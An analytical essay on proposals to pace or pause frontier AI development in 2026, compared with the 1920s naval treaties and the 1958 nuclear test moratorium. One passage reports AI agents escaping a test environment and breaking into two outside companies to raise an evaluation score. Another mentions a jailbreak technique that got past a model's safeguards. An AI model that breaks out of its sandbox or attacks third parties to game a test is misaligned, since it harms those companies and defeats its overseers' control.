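Dario Amodei had a different objection to a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that nobody could have used the extra time well because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. In his view, studying them for safety was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, so time gained now is worth much more.

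By June 2026, his company, Anthropic, was willing to consider a pause on certain conditions. In its *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how the company increasingly uses its own models to build the next ones. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs its successor without human help. They write that Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

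Favaro and Clark think a laboratory that stopped alone would only change who was in the lead. They warn that a developer who secretly kept working during a joint pause could take the lead, and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that such a pause would need both the United States and China to take part.

Anthropic made a conditional offer, though some headlines, such as Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control*, made it sound like a simple appeal to stop. The offer commits the company to little for now, because the verification it depends on does not exist yet. Still, it goes further than anything Washington or Beijing has put forward, because it sets terms that others could try to meet.

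If every AI laboratory stopped on the same day, each would keep its position relative to the others. Anthropic was in a strong position in June, having just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion, and filed confidentially for a stock market listing. With three of the main laboratories approaching listings, they were unlikely to agree on a coordinated pause, according to Fortune (2026).

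On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The statement committed nobody to slowing down, so a company could support it without weakening its competitive position.

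A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden around" its new capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which good intentions are not enough unless the laboratories can check on each other.

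### Slowing down while keeping the lead

Amodei published his own plan on 12 September. In its first step, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, employee-level access to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law was an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

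He also wrote that pacing meant companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. It did not mean halting training or technical progress, he wrote. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a full pause appears only as the highest of four levels of possible coordination with China, and the lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons.

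In the same essay, Amodei asks Washington to stop selling China advanced AI chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible", as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants limits on chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft of models.

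These demands are central to the plan. Amodei hopes that slowing down would add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. But he later estimated that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If American companies fell a year behind schedule and Chinese companies didn't, that lead would be gone. Chinese companies might slow down anyway without newer American models to learn from. If they didn't, something else would have to slow them to keep the lead, and Amodei does not want to rely on an agreement.

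Anthropic had already argued for a large lead in May. Its paper *2028* (2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by ending chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. The paper cites an analysis estimating that Huawei's chip production would provide 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire reached a similar estimate of the lead that tighter controls could produce, and he too wanted to use that lead as leverage.

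The May paper called for democracies to adopt AI faster and did not propose that American companies slow down. It relied on AI-assisted AI research to widen the American lead, because the country with more compute could run more experiments, find better methods, and use the resulting models to improve those methods further. By September, Amodei wanted to restrain this process. He said he had changed his mind because AI research had sped up drastically since about the summer and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. If American companies restrain the process, their lead will grow more slowly than the May paper assumed, and they will depend more on export controls to keep it.

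In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is in tension with the June paper, which welcomed the option of a temporary pause. Amodei may have meant an open-ended halt, or one that China did not join. Even so, a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask which position is Anthropic's.

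### The charge that pacing protects whoever is ahead

Critics replied that Amodei's plan would keep American companies on top. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University tied Amodei's stance to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open models, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, made a more personal version of the complaint in a blog post that went viral in September. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expects AI to match his own specialised programming within a year, but he sees no point in slowing down, because other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. He invites readers to guess what society would look like if Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced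 AI forever. Liu speaks only for himself, but he is in the same prisoner's dilemma as the American laboratories, and Amodei's plan gives him no reason to think he would be better off if everyone cooperated.

The New Indian Express article objects that Amodei's essay asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. That is possible in principle. If American companies halved their pace and export controls cut China's pace by two thirds, both countries would slow down and the gap would still grow. The difficulty is political, since Washington would be asking Beijing to cooperate on safety while cutting off its access to chips. According to the article, the essay devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

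In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, how large it must be, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to make energy, manufacturing and alliances irrelevant.

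Anthropic does not deny that it wants to preserve an American lead. In its May paper, it argues that the lead is worth preserving because the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and repression and would do much more with better systems. The company also argues that a close race makes everyone less careful, with companies skipping tests to release sooner and governments putting off regulation for fear of falling behind. It says safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

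The paper's evidence suggests that Chinese developers were taking fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by the previous year. In tests by a US government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. These figures do not show that a bigger American lead would make Beijing more willing to talk, and the 2024 talks, at which Chinese diplomats complained about export controls, are some evidence against it.

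Amodei gave a further answer in November, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills that would help restrain China. His main proposed precaution is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a new frontier model to improve future ones. One such wait would fit easily within a lead of six to twelve months. The waits would add up if repeated with every new model, although people and older models could keep working in the meantime.

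Critics make the same charge domestically. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to list its shares, while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued after the November essay that incumbents would write rules only they could afford to follow, shutting out newcomers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to dominate the market before their listings.

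Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He wants a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices because recruits and customers ask for them. He says this works better when the company setting the example is in front, but admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, doesn't think its influence on other companies justifies the speedup.

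The charge that these rules would favor the leading company over its domestic competitors is weakest against the waiting period. Anthropic's version applies only to new models that advance the frontier, so a company well behind could keep using its models for research without delay. Such a rule would slow the leader first and make it easier to catch up with. The charge is stronger against audits and risk assessments, which might cost a small company proportionally much more.

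### Who supported pacing and who resisted

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei by the evening of 12 September, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed him. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to let in independent evaluators as well. Musk's full endorsement was "Dario is right."

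In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch them. If he is right, both leaders and followers endorsed the plan, which counts against the idea that pacing appeals only to leaders who want to keep their lead. But the followers also stood to gain, because catching up is easier when the frontier moves more slowly. Nobody who endorsed the plan that weekend had to delay a model as a result.

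Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared. His company sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it has an interest in training continuing at full speed and in opposing export controls.

Meta resisted a different part of the programme. Together with Nvidia and Microsoft, it warned against restrictions on open-weight models, according to CoinGape. Meta is well behind the two leaders and has built much of its position in AI on releasing such models, so restrictions would take away one of its main ways of competing. Nvidia has an interest in open-weight models because it can sell chips to everyone who runs them. Microsoft supports pacing but opposes limits on what it releases.

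An industry letter had also made the case for open models earlier in the summer, appealing to the long tradition of building on existing technology. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that Anthropic had not signed it. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Open weights affect relative standing because they give developers who are behind, including those in China, a strong model to start from. A company that sells access to a closed model loses much more from this than one that sells chips or advertising.

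### What the companies held back in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more dangerous. Dawn reported that the company would now go ahead with a potentially dangerous model if competitors had nearly caught up, and Semafor reported that it would not pause without a significant lead.

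This rule is weak when companies are close together. If two companies at the same level adopted it, neither would pause, because each could cite the other. A company that was ahead could pause only until its nearest rival came close. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the rule would allow a pause of a few months at most. The rule is consistent with the June paper, in which Anthropic also made its restraint depend on what others did.

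Both leading companies nevertheless held back some work later in the year. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press and Reuters reported on the work OpenAI held back in the autumn, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reported on Anthropic's. Some pauses affected pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and others affected reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

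| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until confident of better safeguards |
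| OpenAI, October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Rivals kept releasing models. In August, xAI released Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash, as 9to5Mac and Bloomberg reported. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Hassabis had endorsed pacing a month before the first Gemini 4 release. He broke no promise, because pacing as Amodei defines it allows releases, but Google still competed while Anthropic and OpenAI held models back.

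The summer pauses did not visibly hurt either company's standing. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave it 167 on its capabilities index, the highest score of any model and 17 points above GPT-5 a year earlier. Astra tied for first place that week with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis.

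A long pause could set a company back more than these pauses appear to have done. OpenAI was already discussing Astra's risks in early August, so the model mostly reflects work done before the pauses. Lost training time would show up in the release date or quality of later models. The companies also stopped only some kinds of training, and their researchers could keep working with existing models and preparing the next runs. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back over the same summer, neither had much chance to pull ahead of the other.

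A year-long pause would affect a company differently from a short one. Customers rarely change supplier over a delay of a few weeks, but they might if a rival's model was clearly better for months. Investors might doubt that the company could pay for its data centres, and researchers might leave for laboratories that were still training models. Rivals would also have time to plan around the pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese companies would not necessarily gain the revenue that American laboratories lost. If only one American company paused, much of its lost revenue could go to other American companies.

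Anthropic's November delay is a somewhat better test, because it affects pretraining and followed no safety incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". That is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between a tenth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. Anthropic says the delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Its shares, newly listed that month, rose about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, so investors were not obviously alarmed, though they could not yet know how the delay would affect the next model.

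On the same day, Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve future ones, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, but for now the difference of 46 to 76 days roughly indicates how much longer it would wait if its competitors had to do the same.

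## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

In February 1922, five governments signed a treaty in Washington that fixed the relative sizes of their battle fleets. For every five tons of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) that the United States and Britain could each keep, Japan could keep three, and France and Italy less than two each. Japan had agreed to a lower limit than the United States, which its navy regarded as its most likely enemy. The arrangement lasted until the end of 1936.

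All three leading naval powers had reasons to stop building. An American programme begun in 1916 threatened to overtake Britain, which owed large war debts to American lenders. The Admiralty itself projected that the United States could stay ahead in a race, as John Maurer writes in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*. Japan planned a front line of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, but it was spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy, compared with less than a tenth in the United States, according to Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922). Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had admitted to parliament in 1919 that the country could not keep up. The American government doubted that Congress would fund all the planned ships.

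### Existing strength as the measure

Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 with an offer that *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) sets out ship by ship. The three navies would abandon every capital ship they were building or planning, scrap many older ones, and start no new ones for ten years. The United States would give up about 846,000 tons, or 63 per cent of what its navy had afloat or in hand, and Japan about 449,000 tons, or 60 per cent. Hughes could therefore fairly say that both were making a similar sacrifice.

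Hughes used existing naval strength as the measure because any other starting point would invite each navy to argue for what it thought it needed. This gave the United States, Britain and Japan a ratio of 10:10:6. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes the proposal as an "anchor" for the later bargaining.

But the parties disagreed about what existed. Hughes counted the work already done on unfinished ships, and the United States had fifteen of those, some more than 80 per cent complete. Japan's naval experts wanted to count only finished ships, among which they included the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had listed for scrapping. The tonnages in his proposal give a rough idea of how much this mattered:

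| What counts | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of the American total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finished ships, without the *Mutsu* | 728,000 | 460,000 | 63% |
| Finished ships, with the *Mutsu* | 728,000 | 493,000 | 68% |
| All ships finished or in hand, at full size | 1,346,000 | 749,000 | 56% |

Neither way of counting is obviously wrong. A half-built battleship can't fight, but it could within a year or two, and the United States had already spent more than $330 million on its unfinished ships. Counting unfinished ships in proportion to the work done would put Japan somewhere between the extremes in the table, so 60 per cent was a defensible round number. It also suited the United States, which had the most ships under construction. A pause in AI would raise the same question about a data centre half built, or a model halfway through training, when the pause began.

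### Ten percentage points

Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength, and had treated that figure as its minimum since 1907. According to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, which draws on Japanese naval records, Japanese planners expected an American fleet to cross the Pacific and fight near Japan. They thought the attacker would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender.

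American planners had reached the same figure. William Braisted's chapter in the same book quotes Admiral Robert Coontz, the chief of naval operations, as saying in February 1920 that the United States needed a three-to-two superiority over Japan. He applied the rule in reverse to Britain, and thought an American fleet two-thirds the size of the British one could stop Britain from using its bases in the Atlantic.

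The final treaty gave the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000, an American advantage of 1.67 to 1, according to the official British text from the FCDO (1924). At 70 per cent, Japan would have had 367,500 tons and the American advantage would have been 1.43 to 1. The ten percentage points in dispute therefore amounted to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. The planners' threshold was 350,000 tons, so Japan ended up 35,000 tons, or one such battleship, short of it.

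The rule was only a planning assumption. It equated tonnage with fighting power and left out submarines, aircraft and luck. Coontz justified his figure on the grounds that the United States lacked adequate bases in the Pacific, so the advantage it needed would change if its bases did. Part of the American fleet would also be outside the Pacific when a war began. During the 1920s the navy kept its twelve most powerful battleships in the Pacific and six older ones in the Atlantic. Japan had ten capital ships, so by simple count the Americans had an advantage of only 1.2 to 1 until the Atlantic ships came through the Panama Canal.

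Still, both navies planned by the rule, and each had good reason to think the other did. In October 1920 Japan had obtained a confidential American war plan, from which its naval staff learned that the Americans wanted a ratio of three to two. The two sides already agreed on what the numbers meant, so better communication would not have settled the quarrel. Any ratio would have left one of them with less strength than it thought it needed.

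Japan's delegation was also divided, between its leader, Kato Tomosaburo, and his chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, who was no relation. Both men accepted that American industry could build far more ships than Japan's. Kato Kanji concluded that Japan needed a larger fleet in peacetime, since the United States could quickly make up any shortfall once a war started. Kato Tomosaburo concluded that Japan would gain from any agreement that stopped the Americans building.

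### What Japan got for accepting 60 per cent

Kato Tomosaburo decided almost at once to accept the American ratio. In return, he asked the United States to leave its bases in the Philippines and Guam as they were, because he thought the bases mattered more than a few points in the fleet ratio. Article XIX of the treaty, which HistoryCentral reproduces, kept fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific at their existing level. This barred the United States from new construction west of Hawaii. Japan also accepted limits on its own island bases.

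The ban on new Pacific fortifications compensated Japan in military security, which is also what it lost by accepting a ratio below 70 per cent. The American navy had wanted to turn Guam into a major fortified base. Without one, its fleet would have to fight about 7,000 miles from home with no secure harbour beyond Hawaii. Braisted describes planners spending years trying to get round the problem, at one point with a secret scheme for a mobile base that included floating dry docks. When a senior official asked whether the navy was ready to relieve the Philippines, it lacked, among other things, 40 cruisers, 48 submarines and docks big enough for its heaviest ships. Asada even argues that the treaty made an offensive across the Pacific infeasible for either navy. If so, Japan got roughly the security it had wanted from a 70 per cent ratio without getting the ratio itself.

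American code-breakers helped Hughes insist on 60 per cent. Herbert Yardley, who ran a secret bureau that read foreign telegrams, wrote in his memoir, *The American Black Chamber* (1931), that Tokyo told its delegates on 28 November 1921 to try for 65 per cent if they could not get 70. If they had to accept 60, they were to get a guarantee on Pacific defences in exchange. Hughes could therefore refuse any higher figure without much fear that Japan would walk out. The intercept may have mattered less than Yardley believed, since Kato had already made up his mind, and 65 per cent would still have left the United States with 1.54 to 1, just above the planners' threshold. But it shows how useful it is to know the other side's fallback position, and the book gave Japanese opponents of the treaty another grievance.

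The *Mutsu* was the last obstacle. By 30 November the delegates had agreed on the ratio in principle but were deadlocked over the ship, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. Hughes, Kato and Arthur Balfour of Britain settled the dispute in private meetings at Hughes's home. A contemporary press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past says Kato pleaded for the ship because of the intense feeling about it in Japan, and Balfour agreed provided that the ratio did not change.

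Keeping that ratio required concessions to all three countries. Japan scrapped an older ship, the United States finished two battleships that were more than 90 per cent complete, and Britain got permission to build two new ones (Naval Gazing, 2018). The limit for Britain and the United States rose from the 500,000 tons in Hughes's plan to 525,000, and Japan's rose from 300,000 to 315,000, still exactly 60 per cent of theirs. The exception, which Japan wanted largely for reasons of pride, left the world with five additional modern battleships.

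### The contest moves to cruisers

Hughes had proposed the same 10:10:6 ratio for smaller warships, with 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers for the United States, 270,000 for Japan, and similar limits on submarines. This part of the plan failed. On 24 December 1921 Britain refused any limit on these ships because France was demanding 90,000 tons of submarines, according to a history published by FAS. The treaty limited capital ships and aircraft carriers, but it only capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8 inches.

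Navies soon built up to the cap. Japanese officers came to regard the largest cruisers as "semi-capital ships", and American plans called for forty of them. Japan's navy developed large submarines that could wear down an American fleet on its way across the Pacific. It also trained harder to make up for its smaller numbers, with night exercises so risky that four cruisers collided in August 1927, causing 120 casualties. The competition had moved to whatever the treaty left open, including crew quality, which no treaty could have limited.

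The three powers met in Geneva in 1927 to try to close the gap. The United States and Japan both changed the principle they had argued from earlier to suit the class of ship under discussion. The United States now wanted to apply the battleship ratio to cruisers, in which it had no great lead. Japan proposed to start from existing strength plus the ships each government had already authorised, which would have given it slightly more than 70 per cent of the American total. Six years earlier, Japan had objected to counting ships still under construction.

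Japan's delegates in Geneva worked out a compromise with the British that gave Japan 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers, equality in submarines and 68.7 per cent overall, but the navy ministry in Tokyo ordered them to withdraw it. This did not change the outcome, because the conference broke up over a quarrel between Britain and the United States about types and numbers of cruisers. Those two countries had equal status under the Washington treaty and still could not agree to extend its limits, which is evidence against blaming the treaty's troubles wholly on Japan's inferior rank.

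### The London terms of 1930

Japan went to the next conference, in London, with three demands. American and Japanese negotiators settled them in March 1930:

| Class of ship | What Japan asked for | What Japan got |
|---|---|---|
| Cruisers, destroyers and submarines together | 70% of the American total | 69.75% |
| Heavy cruisers | 70% of the American total | 60% in principle, just over 70% in practice until 1936 |
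| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, the same as the United States |

The United States kept its right to the larger fleet of heavy cruisers but promised not to finish three of them while the treaty lasted. It could tell the Senate that the old ratio still held, and Japan's government could tell its public that the navy would have 70 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength. The hardest question, what the ratio should be, would return when the treaty expired. The same treaty also put off the building of replacement battleships until the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

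The submarine terms show why equality can be of little value. Japan got parity with the United States at 52,700 tons, a third less than it wanted. Its navy planned to use submarines to sink battleships crossing the Pacific, not to fight American submarines, so it cared about how many it had regardless of how many the Americans had.

Kato Kanji, by then head of the naval general staff, compared the offer to a pie crust with no filling. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted it anyway, with the emperor's encouragement, and an assassin fatally wounded him in November 1930. The treaty also had bitter opponents in Washington. Thomas Buckley, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, describes senators and admirals who thought the British had outwitted the United States at both conferences. Few of them wanted to discuss the more than a billion dollars the United States would have to spend just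 to build up to its treaty limits.

Three American administrations in a row had chosen not to spend that money. Kato Kanji claimed in 1930 that Japan already had 74 per cent of American strength in the smaller classes of ship and more than 80 per cent in heavy cruisers. A ratio sets only the most each side may have, so a leader that doesn't build will see its actual advantage shrink below the one it negotiated. A follower that has caught up will then see the agreed ratio as a demand to fall back.

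### Why Japan left

In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It now wanted a common ceiling for all the major navies. At the second London conference, Britain offered to drop ratios and limit only the size and guns of individual ships, but the United States would not accept any increase in Japan's numbers. Japan walked out in January 1936.

Japan's planners had said that a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one was enough for defence. A common ceiling would have gone well beyond that by allowing Japan a fleet as large as the American one. With only one ocean to cover, Japan would then have dominated the western Pacific.

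One explanation for the collapse is that Japan had always resented its inferior rank, and there is plenty of evidence of resentment. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, a witness saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that war with America had begun. The cuts also damaged careers. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one, and three of the young officers involved in a political assassination in 1932 came from the classes most affected by the cuts.

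Japanese naval officers resented the treaty from the start, but Japan stayed in it for more than a decade. As late as 1928, a committee of senior officers told the navy minister that the treaty was on the whole advantageous, because it limited two countries that could easily outbuild Japan. Raising Japan's ratio from 60 to 70 per cent probably would not have satisfied the treaty's opponents. Kato Kanji believed in 1921 that Japan had a sovereign right to parity and that 70 per cent was already a concession. By the late 1920s he thought even 70 per cent was too little. In London Japan got almost exactly 70 per cent overall, and his supporters immediately began working to end the treaty.

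Domestic politics better explains the timing. In 1921 Kato Tomosaburo had enough authority to overrule his own experts, but he died in 1923 and no later navy minister could do the same. After London, the treaty's opponents won control of the navy and forced its leading supporters into early retirement. Saito Makoto, prime minister in 1933, traced the trouble to Kato Kanji's hostility to what Kato Tomosaburo had done in Washington.

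Japan's aims had changed as well. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, after the collapse of world trade had discredited politicians who favoured cooperation with the West. Buckley argues that Hughes's naval limits had worked because he tied them to a wider political settlement in Asia, and that later governments haggled over ratios while the settlement decayed. Kato Kanji also linked naval limits to Asian politics, telling his government in 1930 that the Americans wanted to keep Japan's navy small so that they could dominate China without interference. Once Japan intended to expand there, a fleet adequate only for defence was no longer enough.

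The most likely account combines these explanations. Officers who had hated the ratio since 1921 gained control of the navy around the time that expansion in China made a larger fleet more useful. Because the two changes came so close together, historians can't separate their effects from a single case, and nobody knows whether a treaty with equal limits would have survived the 1930s. The case does show that a proud and suspicious government will sometimes sign a treaty that ranks it second, if its leaders fear an open race more and get something substantial in return.

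The terms of exit also made the treaty easier to sign. Japan had to give two years' notice, and battleships took several years to build and were easy for foreign navies to see under construction, so the other powers had time to respond. Goldstein and Maurer think Britain and the United States still rearmed too slowly, and they partly blame the treaties. A country that left an AI pause could give others much less time to respond, because it could restart a training run the same day.

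## Nuclear and conventional arms control since 1958

On 31 October 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests, and within days all three had stopped testing. They had signed no treaty and agreed on no inspections. The moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 explosions that it had prepared in secret while the talks continued.

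### Preparing to test during the moratorium

At first the United States had more to gain from a ban because it was ahead. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted estimates that American weapons gave more explosive power for their weight, had more uses and needed less nuclear material. Harlan Cleveland of the State Department later said the United States had been willing to sign a ban because it thought it was so far ahead, according to minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*.

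The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, stopped Soviet tests unilaterally in March 1958. Arkadev (1958) forwarded Khrushchev's account to the United Nations in *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Khrushchev said he had known that stopping might put his country at a disadvantage, and complained that the United States had then set off more than thirty explosions in three months. When President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year, Khrushchev called the offer meaningless because a year was "precisely the time required for preparing the next series of tests", a complaint the Americans made about him three years later.

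The Soviet and US governments both left themselves room to resume nuclear testing. In August 1959 Moscow pledged not to test unless the Western powers did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. In December Eisenhower declared the United States "free to resume" after giving notice, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports.

How long the Soviet Union had been preparing to resume testing bears on whether Moscow ever meant to keep its word. Herbert Scoville of the CIA told a meeting of senior officials in November 1961 that Soviet logistical work had probably begun that spring, and that weapon design had continued vigorously since 1958. The United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) described the work at the test site as contingent and dated the decision to resume to late July, when the Berlin crisis added a political motive to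 the military ones. It seems more likely that the Soviet Union was keeping its options open than that it had planned to cheat from the start, but this did not leave the United States any better off.

Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the Soviet Union had oriented its design work towards future tests from the outset. American designers had mostly worked on weapons that could enter the stockpile without testing. Seaborg was then arguing for a new American test series, so he had a reason to emphasise the damage, but figures President John F. Kennedy gave in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) support him. Kennedy said that 14 of the new Soviet tests had yields of a megaton or more, bringing the Soviet total in that range to 30, compared with 20 for the United States. The Soviet Union must therefore have conducted only 16 such tests before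 it resumed testing, so a single autumn had reversed the American lead in the number of megaton-range tests.

Kennedy added that the tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. Seaborg told the November meeting that it was almost impossible to say who was ahead because so many factors were involved. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought it mattered less whether the United States equalled the Soviet Union in every kind of weapon technology than whether it lacked anything it needed for its security.

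The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, told his American counterpart over lunch that Moscow had resumed testing only because it feared the United States was ahead, and that it now knew the Americans were "definitely not ahead of us". Tsarapkin had good reason to justify his government's decision, but his explanation fits the earlier American one. If Washington liked the moratorium because it preserved an American lead, Moscow had a motive to end it.

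American officials could not find a way to stop this happening again. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that Kennedy wanted inspectors to look for preparations for tests as well as explosions. But his advisers had already concluded in November that nothing they could add to the draft treaty would prevent preparations. One adviser suggested that the United States prepare to test too. Seaborg thought this was not feasible, and Kennedy told the public that good scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never happen.

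The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so the laboratories still had work to do and could keep their staff. Khrushchev refused all inspections at the start of the final talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, but this narrower ban did not need them.

The *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* sets out the Joint Chiefs of Staff's conditions for a treaty. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to achieve, an important advantage that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Successful cheating must not seriously affect the military balance, and withdrawal must be easy. A treaty that fell short on the first two conditions had to bring adequate compensation elsewhere.

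The chiefs acknowledged that the treaty did not fully meet their first condition. They judged that the Soviet Union was probably ahead in the largest weapons, and that the United States could not catch up without testing in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union could probably use underground tests to catch up in small weapons, where the Americans led. The chiefs supported the treaty anyway, partly because it might deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They also wanted vigorous underground testing, well-staffed laboratories, better detection and facilities ready to resume atmospheric tests. They worried most that the treaty would make the West complacent.

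McGuire attributes the 1963 agreements to the fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis nine months earlier, and thinks China's leaders are more sceptical of arms control because they never had such an experience. The crisis probably helped, but the United States had already offered a draft of the limited ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the draft did not require the inspections that the Soviet Union had always refused.

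### More missiles for one side, more warheads for the other

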